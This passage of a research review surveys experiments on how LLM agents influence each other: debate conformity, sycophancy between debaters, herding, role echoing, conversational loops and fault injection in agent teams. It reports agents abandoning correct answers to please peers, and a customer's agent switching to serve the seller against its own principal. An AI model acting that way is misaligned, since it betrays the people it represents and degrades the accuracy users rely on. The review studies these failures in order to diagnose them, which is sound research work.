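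Batra and colleagues also found direct evidence that peers cause some changes of answer. They took replies in which an agent had changed its answer, went back to the point just before it wrote any reasoning, and made it answer immediately. In debate, Qwen's immediate answer matched its eventual new answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% in the control. The other two models showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap for Llama. In many cases, then, reading the peers' messages was enough to change the answer, though this doesn't explain why agents adopt a peer's answer.

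Coherent reasoning can disrupt a model even when it has nothing to do with the question, which is another reason to distrust unrelated reasoning as a placebo. In a follow-up with Qwen, the researchers inserted text just before the immediate answer. The gap between debate and control stayed at 47 points when the text was a repeated neutral sentence, but fell to 4.6 when it was Qwen's own reasoning about a different question.

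### Larger, mixed and newer groups

For identical agents in debates of one to three rounds, these experiments agree that many answers change without peers and that peers cause further changes. They also agree that the final vote is usually no better than one taken after the agents reconsider alone. All the questions had a short answer that a program could check, and all the agents in a debate had the same information. Peers might contribute more if each agent had read different documents, because asking an agent again can't give it evidence it has never seen.

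Bertalanič and Fortuna ran smaller tests of other teams, mostly with 100 questions each. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, scored 58.6% in mathematics after debate and 63.0% after self-correction. Agents running Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, changed at most 6.1% of their answers in any round of debate. They scored 90% on the exam questions after debate and 87% after self-correction, a difference of only three questions.

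The clearest success for debate came from a mixed team of Llama and Ministral, which scored 62.0% in mathematics after debate and 50.0% after self-correction, although the researchers ran this test only once. On the exam questions, the same team did worse after debate, scoring 48.0% compared with 54.5%. Debate may be more useful between different models, but neither this experiment nor the one by Wynn and colleagues shows when the benefit outweighs the harm.

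Newer models may change their answers much less often. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) set up debates on 50 survey questions about political and social issues, using Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. The agents' last answers matched their first in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons. Their messages to each other varied far more. They reported strong agreement with a peer in at least 70.7% of replies when told to seek common ground, and in at most 19.3% when told to challenge each other. An agent may therefore write that it agrees with a peer without having changed its answer.

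These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate helped. A model may also hold a political opinion more firmly than an uncertain answer to a physics problem. None of the experiments with a no-peer control tested a current frontier model, so we don't know how often such models change an answer without peers, or whether peers improve the vote. Anyone who runs debates between these models can find out by running a no-peer control several times and comparing its votes with the debate's.

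## Why agents adopt each other's answers, and how errors spread

No-peer controls show that peers cause some changes of answer, but not why an agent adopts what its peers wrote. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, and in 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Informational influence occurs when a person treats other people's answers as evidence, since the others may know better. Normative influence occurs when a person agrees with others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict.

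Peer influence on a language model looks informational if it varies with how reliable the peers are, and normative if it varies with who will see the answer or with the penalty for disagreeing.

### When copying the majority is sound

Suppose an agent answers yes to a yes-or-no question and three peers answer no. Each of the four is right 70% of the time, and nothing else favours either answer. If their errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The agent's own answer cancels out one peer's:

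odds of "no" = (7/3)³ × (3/7) = 49/9

The chance that the peers are right is therefore 84%, and the agent should switch.

If the three peers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, their three answers provide no more evidence than one. The odds are then (7/3) × (3/7) = 1, and the agent has no reason to switch. Real copies fall between this case and full independence. If the three give one shared answer half the time and independent answers the other half, their unanimous "no" is right 58% of the time.

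The agent sees three messages in every case. If it treats three copies of one answer as three independent answers, it makes an error of inference, which can look just like a tendency to go along with the group. This error is easy to make after a debate, because Batra and colleagues found that the final answers of three identical agents could provide little more evidence than a single answer.

### How much weight models give to advisers

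*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) compared nine models with this kind of calculation. Each model chose between two options that were equally likely at the start, such as appendicitis and another disease. It received one clue of its own, such as vomiting, and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how often the clue and each adviser were right, and these rates differed between the medical, legal and investment tasks.

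The models mostly followed the evidence, choosing the likelier option in at least 85% of trials and in all trials where the evidence was strongest. The researchers also estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 matches the calculation above, and a higher weight means a model treated the source as better evidence than it was.

| Task | Stated reliability | Own clue | Human advisers | AI advisers |
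|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the legal task, where every source was barely better than chance, the models gave the advisers too much weight. When the advisers' evidence exactly balanced the models' own clue, the models followed the clue in 40% of legal trials, compared with 54% of medical and 61% of investment trials. The researchers conclude that high uncertainty adds a "normative-like" influence to the informational one.

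The models may still have been treating the advisers' answers as information, since the experiment did not vary approval, the presence of an audience or the consequences of disagreeing. The excess weight is also smaller than it looks. If an adviser is right 55% of the time, a weight of 1.55 amounts to treating the adviser as right about 58% of the time. The prompt described the legal advisers as experienced experts, so a model might reasonably treat them as slightly more reliable than 55%. When the evidence is evenly balanced, following the advisers does not reduce accuracy.

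Each reliability level was also tested in a different scenario, so the legal setting rather than the uncertainty may have caused the difference. Running the legal task at both 55% and 70% reliability would separate the two effects.

### Secret and named ballots

Informational influence is easier to rule out when a question has no right answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) placed six models in an imaginary meeting that had to choose a fruit to display in a room. In the prompt, they gave the model a private preference, such as apple, and told it that the people it had consulted all preferred banana. They then added one sentence stating either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see each member's vote.

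Four of the six models voted with their four peers more often when the ballot was public. The public ballot barely changed how often GPT-5.1 conformed, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform more under any condition.

Making a ballot public gives no information about which fruit looks better, so this is fairly direct evidence of normative influence. It doesn't show that a model would give up a correct answer for the same reason, because the preference here came from the prompt and the model lost nothing by abandoning it. Three of the models also ran at temperature zero, where most of the 120 repeats in each condition would give the same vote, so the repeats do little to show whether the result would hold with different wording.

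The models responded to information too. When the prompt said that the peers had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting, five of the six models conformed more.

The researchers also tested whether a particular speaker could gain influence over the models. Four models agreed more with a speaker whose earlier proposals had won support. Three models agreed more with a different speaker who wore the same colour of shirt as the popular one. One model showed the reverse, and the other two never conformed in this test, so the evidence for the shirt effect is weak.

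#### Looking for the difference inside the model

Bito and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B just before it voted. They subtracted the activity under the secret ballot from the activity under the public one, and did the same for peers who had and had not seen the room. Through about the first 25 layers, the cosine similarity between the two differences was below zero, on a scale from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The researchers suggest the model may represent the two kinds of conformity differently.

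But one pair of prompts differed in a sentence about ballots, and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting. Sentences on different subjects should produce different activity even in a model that never conforms. A stronger test would add the "public ballot" difference in activity to a run with a secret ballot and see whether the vote changes. Chen, Ying and colleagues intervened in this way when they traced the effect of a user's opinion, but Bito and colleagues only compared the recordings.

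### Agreeing in public

If agents conform to avoid conflict, they may say one thing in the group and another in private. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looked for groups in which most agents publicly accept a policy they privately oppose.

YS put agents in groups of 20 to discuss a policy, such as phasing out gas-powered leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 agents a private objection to the policy and the other four a sincere reason to support it. The opponents' prompts also said that other people seemed to favour the policy, and asked the opponents to fit in. YS first asked each agent for its honest view in private, then ran two rounds of group discussion with eight speakers in each. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents conformed in public.

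In these figures, agents that took no side count as conforming. A program classified each statement by searching it for words of support or opposition. In a check on 100 scenarios with one model, human readers agreed with the program's classifications 82% of the time and found somewhat more conformity overall.

YS removed the request to fit in and the remark about what others thought from its prompts, since these were practically instructions to conform. Conformity still ranged from 52% for Llama 3.3 70B to 92% for Kimi K2.7. YS's conclusion that conformity emerges from the interaction and not from instructions is too strong, because the prompts still named the authority behind the policy and described the setting. In one example, the setting was a staff meeting with someone from human resources present. YS had also designed the scenarios so that dissent would have negative social consequences.

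The experiment does not show whether the agents still disagreed in private when they conformed. YS asked for their private views only before the discussion, so some may have changed their minds during it. Asking again in private afterwards would settle this.

YS asked agents from three models, after the discussion, what share of members opposed the policy. Their average estimates ranged from 42% to 66%, although the true figure was 80%. This suggests an informational explanation, in which each agent's silence misleads the others about what the group thinks. To test whether a dissenter could prompt others to object openly, YS inserted one of three messages and counted the groups in which open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points.

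| Message from the dissenter | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have concerns. Am I the only one? | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several people privately share my concerns | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| An anonymous poll found that 80% of us oppose this | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

The poll didn't work best for any of the four models, and with GPT-4o it worked less well than a lone objection. It should have worked best if the agents stayed silent mainly because of a mistaken belief about the others. They may have doubted the poll, since they had only the dissenter's word for it. Still, correcting their beliefs about the group was not enough to make most of them speak up.

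As in Qian's debates, then, written agreement is a poor measure of whether an agent has adopted an answer.

### Sycophancy among debaters

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of sycophancy toward users to sycophancy between agents. They call a debater sycophantic if it puts harmony ahead of its task, for example by dropping a correct answer to match a peer. A sycophantic judge repeats a debater's conclusion without evaluating it. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B to run five-round debates between two or three agents on exam and common-sense questions.

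Their main measure covers debates that begin in disagreement, with at least one agent right. They call the disagreement "collapsed" unless every agent is right at the end. Without a judge, this happened in 55% to 86% of such debates between two agents and 27% to 52% of those between three. The term is misleading, because a debate also counts as collapsed if the correct agent keeps its answer but fails to convince another.

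Yao and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to rate how far each debater echoed its peers instead of reasoning independently. Across the debate set-ups for common-sense questions, these ratings were closely correlated with how often agents gave up correct answers (r = 0.902). They infer that superficial agreement explains the lost answers. But they prompted GPT-5 mini to consider whether the agent had changed its response to match the others, so the two measures partly count the same event. They also had no control without peers, so it is unclear how many of the correct answers agents would have given up anyway.

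#### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Assigning roles gives better evidence, because the researchers change the behaviour directly. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first to a "peacemaker" that pleases the other agents even when that makes it less accurate.

Two Qwen debaters scored 83.6% on common-sense questions with no assigned role and 82.0% when both were peacemakers. One Qwen and one Llama debater scored between 79.0% and 82.1% depending on their roles, and did best when both were troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations of roles was 5.9 points, for Llama and Qwen on exam questions. Some of that gap is probably chance, since it compares the extremes of as many as 81 combinations.

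The best combinations often paired an agreeable agent with a more independent one, and Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the roles. A debater that never changes its answer can't correct a mistake when a peer is right. Giving the judge a more or less agreeable role hardly affected accuracy.

Explicitly telling debaters to please others does little harm, partly because they agree on most questions from the start. Their roles matter only on the questions where they disagree.

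#### Yielding over several rounds

The sycophancy ratings usually rose after the first round, as agents became less willing to defend correct answers. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend stopping after two or three rounds. Earlier concessions may make further ones more likely, as in conversations with a persistent user.

Another possible explanation for the rise is that the later ratings involve harder questions, on which the agents were less sure of their answers. The ratings cover only rounds in which the agents disagreed, so the later ones come from disputes that earlier rounds had not settled. Having the agents reconsider alone for the same number of rounds would show how much of the growing instability depends on peers.

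### Small shifts in numerical beliefs

In a large group, many small shifts can add up to a large one. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured the shifts in single exchanges and used them to predict where whole groups end up. It tested eight open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Each test starts with a claim, such as that humans use only 10% of their brains, and asks how likely it is to be true. Dhayalkar wrote the model's first reply, for example "35", in the model's own turn, so the transcript presented it as the model's own estimate. The next message reported that another participant had said 80%, and the model gave a new estimate. Dhayalkar calculated the peer's weight as follows:

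weight = (new estimate − old estimate) / (peer's estimate − old estimate)

A model that moves from 35% to 53% when its peer's estimate is 80% covers 18 of the 45 points between them, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the model ignored the peer, 1 means it adopted the peer's estimate, and a negative weight means it moved away from that estimate.

In the classical theory of consensus, each member of a group moves to a weighted average of the opinions it sees, so its new opinion must lie between the old ones. The models' new estimates fell outside that range in 22% to 68% of exchanges. But models also change their estimates when merely asked to reconsider. When Dhayalkar counted only the cases that this drift could not explain, the rate fell to between 4% and 38%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 41.4% to 3.7%.

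Between 5% and 24% of the weights were negative, which Dhayalkar describes as active repulsion from the peer. This figure doesn't account for the drift. For example, a model at 80% might rise to 90% if asked to reconsider alone, but only to 85% after seeing a peer's estimate of 50%. Its weight would be negative because its estimate moved away from 50%, even though the estimate ended lower than it would have without the peer.

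#### From one exchange to a whole group

If every round raises the group's average belief by the same amount b, the average after T rounds is:

average after T rounds = starting average + T × b, up to a maximum of 1

With a shift of 2 percentage points per round, a group that starts at 30% reaches 90% after 30 rounds. The starting opinions then affect only how long the group takes to get there.

Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds. The average belief in false claims ended at 73% in groups running Qwen2.5-7B, 79% with Gemma 3 4B and 14% with Llama 3.1 8B. Changing which agents could talk to each other affected the final average by at most 11 points, while the choice of model affected it by up to 82. The wording of the messages also mattered in simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured shifts in belief. Qwen2.5-7B's final average over several kinds of claim was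 76% with neutral messages and 48% when the peers sounded certain.

The group runs used only two false claims, the one about the brain and one about seeing the Great Wall of China from the Moon. They also lacked the control that greatly reduced the first result. Agents that merely reconsidered for eight rounds might have drifted to the same false beliefs without exchanging any messages. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, raised its estimates about as much for false claims as for true ones, which looks more like a tendency to give higher numbers than persuasion.

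### Herding

Even careful reasoners can spread an error if they answer one after another. Suppose each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier answers, but not the clues behind them. The first two agents say yes. A third agent whose clue says no should still say yes, because two answers outweigh one clue. Its answer therefore reveals nothing about its clue. The fourth agent is in the same position, and so is everyone after it. Economists call this an information cascade.

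The first two agents are both wrong in 9% of groups (0.3 × 0.3) and both right in 49%. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next pair starts over. In the long run, about 16% of groups (9/(9 + 49)) settle on the wrong answer, and adding more agents doesn't prevent this. A majority vote among a hundred agents who answered independently would almost never be wrong.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for similar behaviour. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each agent had a short profile listing its age, country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

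For each model, 1,440 agents formed an "independent world" in which they couldn't see each other's choices. In eight other worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In eight more worlds, the software also sorted the songs by that number. Every world started with the same songs and no recommendations, so differences between parallel worlds show how much the results depend on the early choices.

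To find out how much variation chance alone would produce, the researchers repeatedly split the independent world into random halves. The halves were nearly identical, but in every model the worlds with visible counts differed from one another far more.

They measured how far each world departed from independent choices by its KL divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over the 48 songs

Here pᵢ is a song's share of the recommendations in a world with visible counts, and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. D is zero if all the shares match. The models' average D was about nine times the human value from Music Lab when the counts were visible, and about four times when the list was also sorted.

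The next table gives correlations for the worlds with sorted lists. The first column of figures compares songs' popularity with their popularity in the independent world. The second compares the first 30 agents' choices with those of all later agents.

| Population | With independent choices | First 30 with later agents |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
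| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the bottom two rows, the winning songs had little to do with what the same model chose independently, so shared tastes between early and late agents are unlikely to explain the high figures in the last column. In those populations, the first 30 agents practically decided the outcome for the other 690.

Models that scored higher on a general index of ability departed less from the choices they made independently (rank correlation of −0.85 in the sorted worlds). Newer models may therefore herd less on a task this simple.

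#### Whether the herd corrects itself

In Music Lab, people's later choices moved closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices moved toward it in some worlds and away from it in others, and in the sorted worlds the average change was close to zero. The comparison is approximate, because the people listened to different songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. The models might also have recovered in a longer run.

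These results fit an informational explanation well. The agents exchanged no messages, and nobody rewarded or criticised their choices. A recommendation is real evidence about a song, since the agent that made it had read the lyrics, and little can be learned from a title alone. Herding decreased but did not disappear when agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. As with the three copies of one model, a hundred recommendations are not a hundred independent judgements if most of the agents were following the same few earlier ones.

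The experiment shows that judgements became less independent, but it can't measure accuracy because the songs have no correct ranking. On a factual question, the effect of the same feedback on accuracy would depend on whether the early answers were right.

### The same amount of writing without a partner

Agents that talk for many rounds also fill their contexts with their own text, which can affect their later replies even without peer influence. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested this with a control in which agents still write but have no partner.

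In the experiment, groups of eight agents, all copies of the same Qwen3 model, were asked to divide a budget. Half the agents received a private brief that favoured one set of priorities, and the other half received a brief that favoured another. In the conversation condition, agents with the same brief talked in pairs for 30 rounds. In the private-generation control, agents had the same briefs and made the same number of model calls as in the conversation condition, but used the calls to reason, reconsider and reflect alone. In a third condition, agents received only the brief.

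Before and after, the agents filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The table shows how much their scores changed, added up over five traits, in two scenarios, one about community grants and one about retraining workers.

| Condition | Community grants | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Brief and private writing | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Brief and conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

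Conversation increased the change by 0.917 in the first scenario and 0.912 in the second, compared with the brief alone. Private writing increased it by 0.688 and 0.713, about three-quarters as much. The differences between conversation and private writing, 0.230 and 0.200, could be due to chance (p = 0.143 and 0.392). With eight groups in one condition and five in the other, the test could also have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with partners adding nothing, or adding about half a point.

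Most of the change that Zheng and colleagues attribute to interaction occurs even without a partner, though the total effect is clear. Every score also includes noise from answering the questionnaire twice. Agents with neither a brief nor a conversation changed by about 1.19 and 0.98, more than those with only a brief. At temperature zero, agents with only a brief gave the same answers both times, and the effect of conversation rose to 1.227 and 1.094. Repeating the private-writing condition at temperature zero would give a cleaner estimate of what partners add.

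The partners' influence was easier to see in what the agents wrote about the budget than in their questionnaire answers, where much of the change came from writing at length. Over the 30 rounds, agents that talked to each other described their views in increasingly similar words, which did not happen when they wrote alone.

Agents that have talked to each other share a history, so Zheng and colleagues count each group of eight as one observation in their main tests. They estimate that counting the agents separately could overstate the effective amount of evidence by a factor of up to 1.91. Likewise, a user who lets eight agents confer before asking for their opinions may not get eight independent opinions.

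## Loss of role, repetition and failed handovers between agents

A group of agents can do badly without any of them changing an answer. A customer's agent may start talking like the seller, or one agent's result may never reach the agent that needs it. A test that checks only whether the group finished can miss these failures.

### Taking over the partner's role

In one simulation, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro had to book a hotel room for a customer. The hotel's agent confirmed the reservation to "Mr. Smith". The customer's agent then confirmed it back to Mr. Smith and said it looked forward to welcoming him to the hotel. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) give that name to this failure, in which an agent drops its assigned role and takes on its partner's.

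The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer's agent and a seller's agent. The agents arranged hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each had its own goals, tools and private information, and saw only the other's messages. GPT-4o then read every conversation that ended in a deal and judged whether either agent had left its role.

The rate of echoing ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the customer's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations in all three kinds of business, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 17% of conversations when buying supplies and 58% when buying cars. Models that reasoned echoed only slightly less, averaging 32.8% compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and more reasoning effort made no difference. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

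About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, so the problem would not have shown up in the completion rate. In one car sale, the customer's agent acted as if it worked for the dealer. It offered to include a backup camera and named a lower total price, and the dealer's agent accepted.

The measured rate also depends on which model acts as judge. On one sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations, while three other models flagged between 38% and 46%. Human reviewers confirmed 87% of the cases GPT-4o had flagged and found few it had missed, so the other judges probably flagged too many. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead infer that their own rates may be too low.

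### How far the prompt is to blame

The researchers tested whether a vague prompt caused the echoing by writing three descriptions of each role and keeping the tasks, tools and models the same. The shortest only named the role. The next added what the customer wanted. The longest also told the agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% with all three, and the longest description did not eliminate echoing in the other susceptible models. A vague role description therefore can't be the whole explanation.

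However, this comparison did not correct a flaw in the hotel prompts. Below the role description, all three prompts for the customer's agent included the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and an instruction to increase the value of the booking. Both would suit the hotel's agent better. Even "customer agent" could mean someone who serves customers. A fairer test would remove every line that suits the hotel's agent. Still, GPT-5 rarely echoed with the same prompts, so the wording alone does not produce the failure.

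### Fading instructions, imitation or habit

One possible cause of echoing is that the role instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely in later turns. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end, when the seller was confirming the deal. The customer's agent may echo at that point because of what the seller has just written, rather than the conversation's length. When GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed, they began around turn 3 or 4.

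The confirmation to Mr. Smith looks more like imitation, since it repeats much of the hotel's previous message. Models also copied a pattern against their instructions in the running-sum experiment, where they stopped reasoning because their earlier turns contained only answers.

Customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents in every kind of business, which imitation alone doesn't explain, since it should affect both sides. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Developers train chat models to serve people, which is also the seller's job. An agent that loses the customer's role may be returning to its usual manner, which happens to resemble the seller's.

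Results from simulated medical consultations are inconclusive. Some patient agents interpreted their own blood-sugar readings as a doctor would. Most models echoed less often than in business conversations, but Llama 3.1 8B's echoing rate rose from 11.5% to 30%.

The researchers also tried two kinds of reminder. When every reply had to include a short statement of the agent's role, echoing fell below 10% in the GPT and Claude models. They did not test this reminder on the Gemini models, which included the worst case. It could have worked by renewing the instruction, or by giving the agent its own role statements to imitate. The other reminder added the role description to the agent's previous message every few turns. Agents copied it into what they sent their partner, much as Kimi-VL-A3B copied "Noted.", and went on echoing. Because of the copying, this failure is weak evidence about whether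 instructions fade.

Pairing the customer's agent with a curt private seller would help tell the explanations apart. If the agent still starts offering assistance, it has returned to its trained habit, but if it becomes curt, it is imitating the seller. Adding unrelated small talk before the deal would test whether a longer conversation weakens the instructions. Without such tests, we don't know what causes echoing. We also don't know whether it matters that the words come from a partner, because no experiment has kept the words the same and changed only who appears to have written them.

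Models can also leave the role of assistant in long chats with people, for example by claiming a special bond with the user. In the replayed conversations with people who reported delusions, such claims became more common as the conversations got longer, and copying from earlier replies could not explain all of the increase. The rest could come from the instructions losing influence or from the users' own affectionate messages.

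### Loops between two models

Two models that only respond to each other can end up repeating themselves. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, two models without chat training. Each conversation began with a sentence from a source such as a novel or a news article. The models then took turns for 25 rounds, writing at most 50 tokens per turn.

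The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into a loop. One conversation began with train stations at night, then moved on to coffee shops and a list of errands, with "I like to go to the local" before each place. Once a phrase like this had appeared a few times, both models kept repeating it.

The repetition appears to have a technical cause, which is that the most likely next words after several copies of a phrase are another copy. The transcript had no speaker labels, roles or instructions, so neither model could have been deferring to a partner. The length of the conversation is also an unlikely cause, because each model received only the other's latest output.

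The experiment doesn't show that looping requires two models. A single model that continued its own text for the same number of steps might loop just as often, and this control would be easy to run. The 70% rate also doesn't apply to current assistants, which have chat training and usually a task.

A program can detect such loops by comparing consecutive messages. One of the measures Maiti and colleagues used is the Jaccard distance:

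distance = 1 − (number of different words in both messages) / (number of different words in either message)

"I like to go to the local bank" and "I like to go to the local library" contain eight different words in total and share six of them, so the distance between them is 0.25. Identical messages have a distance of 0. The researchers counted a conversation as a loop when the distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Measures based on meaning gave a clearer signal, because models can repeat an idea in new words.

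Some of the 15 conversations that didn't loop strayed from their subject, and a few switched abruptly to computer code or lists of numbers. These models had no task, but when agents have one and gradually stop working on it, researchers call this problem drift. According to Maiti and colleagues, earlier work by Becker found fewer failures in shorter conversations between agents. But harder problems may also take longer to discuss, so the cause of problem drift is unclear. Researchers could test whether agents had forgotten the original task by restating it late in a discussion and comparing the result with that of a neutral message of the same length.

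### Labels for failures in a team

Many agent teams divide a job instead of debating an answer. One agent plans, another does the work and a third checks it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used set of labels for what goes wrong in such teams. Annotators apply the labels to traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent wrote and did.

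MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists the groups as specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. These are roughly faults in how people set up the team of agents, faults between the agents, and faults in checking the result.

The labels help to separate failures that look alike. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) advises asking whether an agent reported to be stuck in a loop is repeating a step or whether the conversation has started over. In MAST, a repeated step is a specification issue and a restart is a form of misalignment. Meiklejohn considers misalignment the hardest group to fix, because clearer role descriptions often help with specification issues but not when agents misjudge what their partners need to know.

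Counting these labels doesn't show what caused the failures. Suppose a planner leaves out a requirement, the programmer writes the same function three times, and the reviewer approves it. The omission may have caused both the repetition and the bad approval, or the reviewer might have approved bad work anyway. Finding a fault in 40% of failed runs isn't enough either, because it may appear in 40% of successful ones too. Finding the cause requires a second run that differs only in the suspected fault.

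### Planting a fault and running the task again

Engineers have long tested computer systems by deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to teams of language models, with 15 types of fault and three ways to introduce them.

The first method changes a prompt. For example, the software merges the roles of developer and tester, or tells an agent to treat everything another agent writes as true. The second rewrites an agent's output before it reaches the recipient, for example by removing a requirement from a plan or replacing "likely" with a definite claim. The third changes where messages go without changing their wording, for example by sending an agent's message back to that agent until it is stuck in a loop.

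In three kinds of team, designs that let agents return to earlier work withstood over 40% of the faults that made a one-way sequence of agents collapse. Stronger models followed instructions more strictly, which made them more vulnerable when the planted fault was an instruction.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied messages that arrive late, damaged or not at all. They gave 100 tasks to teams running DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two Qwen models, and repeated each task with and without a planted fault. The run without a fault passed through the same software, which left its messages unchanged. The researchers calculated the harm as follows:

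loss = (faulted runs that failed although the matching clean run succeeded) / (all faulted runs whose matching clean run succeeded)

Leaving out tasks that the team failed anyway keeps those failures from counting as effects of the fault.

The results show why labels in a trace can mislead. In 1,457 runs, the fault visibly disrupted the team's work, but the team still succeeded. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. Lost messages usually stopped the work or caused an obvious delay. Messages that arrived incomplete were much harder to notice, and 76.2% of the failures they caused gave no immediate sign.

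#### Where the handover fails

The harm also depends on whether the team can recover the lost information. The next table shows DeepSeek's success rate on administrative tasks on a test website after one message was lost. It covers only tasks that the team completed when no message was lost.

| Team | Request to the worker lost | Website's response lost | Worker's evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
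| Sequence of agents | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Supervisor and worker | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Sequence with an extra path | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

If the website's response went missing, the worker could often look again. Of 110 such runs by the first two kinds of team, 82 later received another table, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that did not receive another table all failed. But by the time the worker handed over its evidence, it had finished using the website, so nobody fetched the information again.

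In the bottom row, the team sent a second copy of the evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision, and the fault affected only the first copy. Zhou and colleagues call this arrangement "flat" and report that it succeeded in 53.0% of all faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequence and 3.2% for the team with a supervisor. But the gain came almost entirely from runs in which evidence was lost or damaged, so it shows the value of a spare copy more than the value of a flat organisation. A fault that damaged both copies would remove the advantage.

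The name of a team structure is generally a poor guide to how well the team handles faults. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, researchers planted agents that make mistakes, and the "hierarchical" team's performance fell least, by 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In that team, two agents under a leader exchanged messages with each other. In Zhou and colleagues' team, also called hierarchical, the supervisor depended on one delivery from one worker, so the two teams gave their members very different chances to catch a fault.

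Zhou and colleagues' failure rates are also higher than they would be if only the answer counted, because some tasks required the team to support its answer with evidence it had received. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three pieces of evidence, and the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was right. On software repairs, incomplete evidence caused failure in 100% of runs, while altered evidence caused it in only 3.1%. This difference probably reflects the grader's requirements as much as the agents' need for the evidence.

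The planted handover faults are technical causes, because the experiment changed the content or delivery of a message, not its author. Any failure added by MAS-FIRE's instruction to trust another agent is social under the definition used here, because it depends on who the source is, even though no agent applied pressure.

Planted faults also provide failed runs whose cause is known in advance. *Aegis* contains 9,533 traces with the faulty agent marked, which researchers can use to test methods for finding that agent. Fault injection measures how much harm a fault does when it occurs, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work. To measure frequency, researchers still have to examine traces from real runs.

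### Losing track of a shared project

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of Claude agents in 11 days. The first attempts had failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that stores every statement to be proved and the smaller statements on which it depends. An agent could look up which statements were ready to work on instead of reconstructing this from its own context or other agents' messages. This suggests that failure had a technical cause, namely missing or outdated information about the project. But the platform also made proofs faster to check and easier to reuse, so the shared record may not fully explain the success.

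Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents also checked each other's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem estimated to take months.

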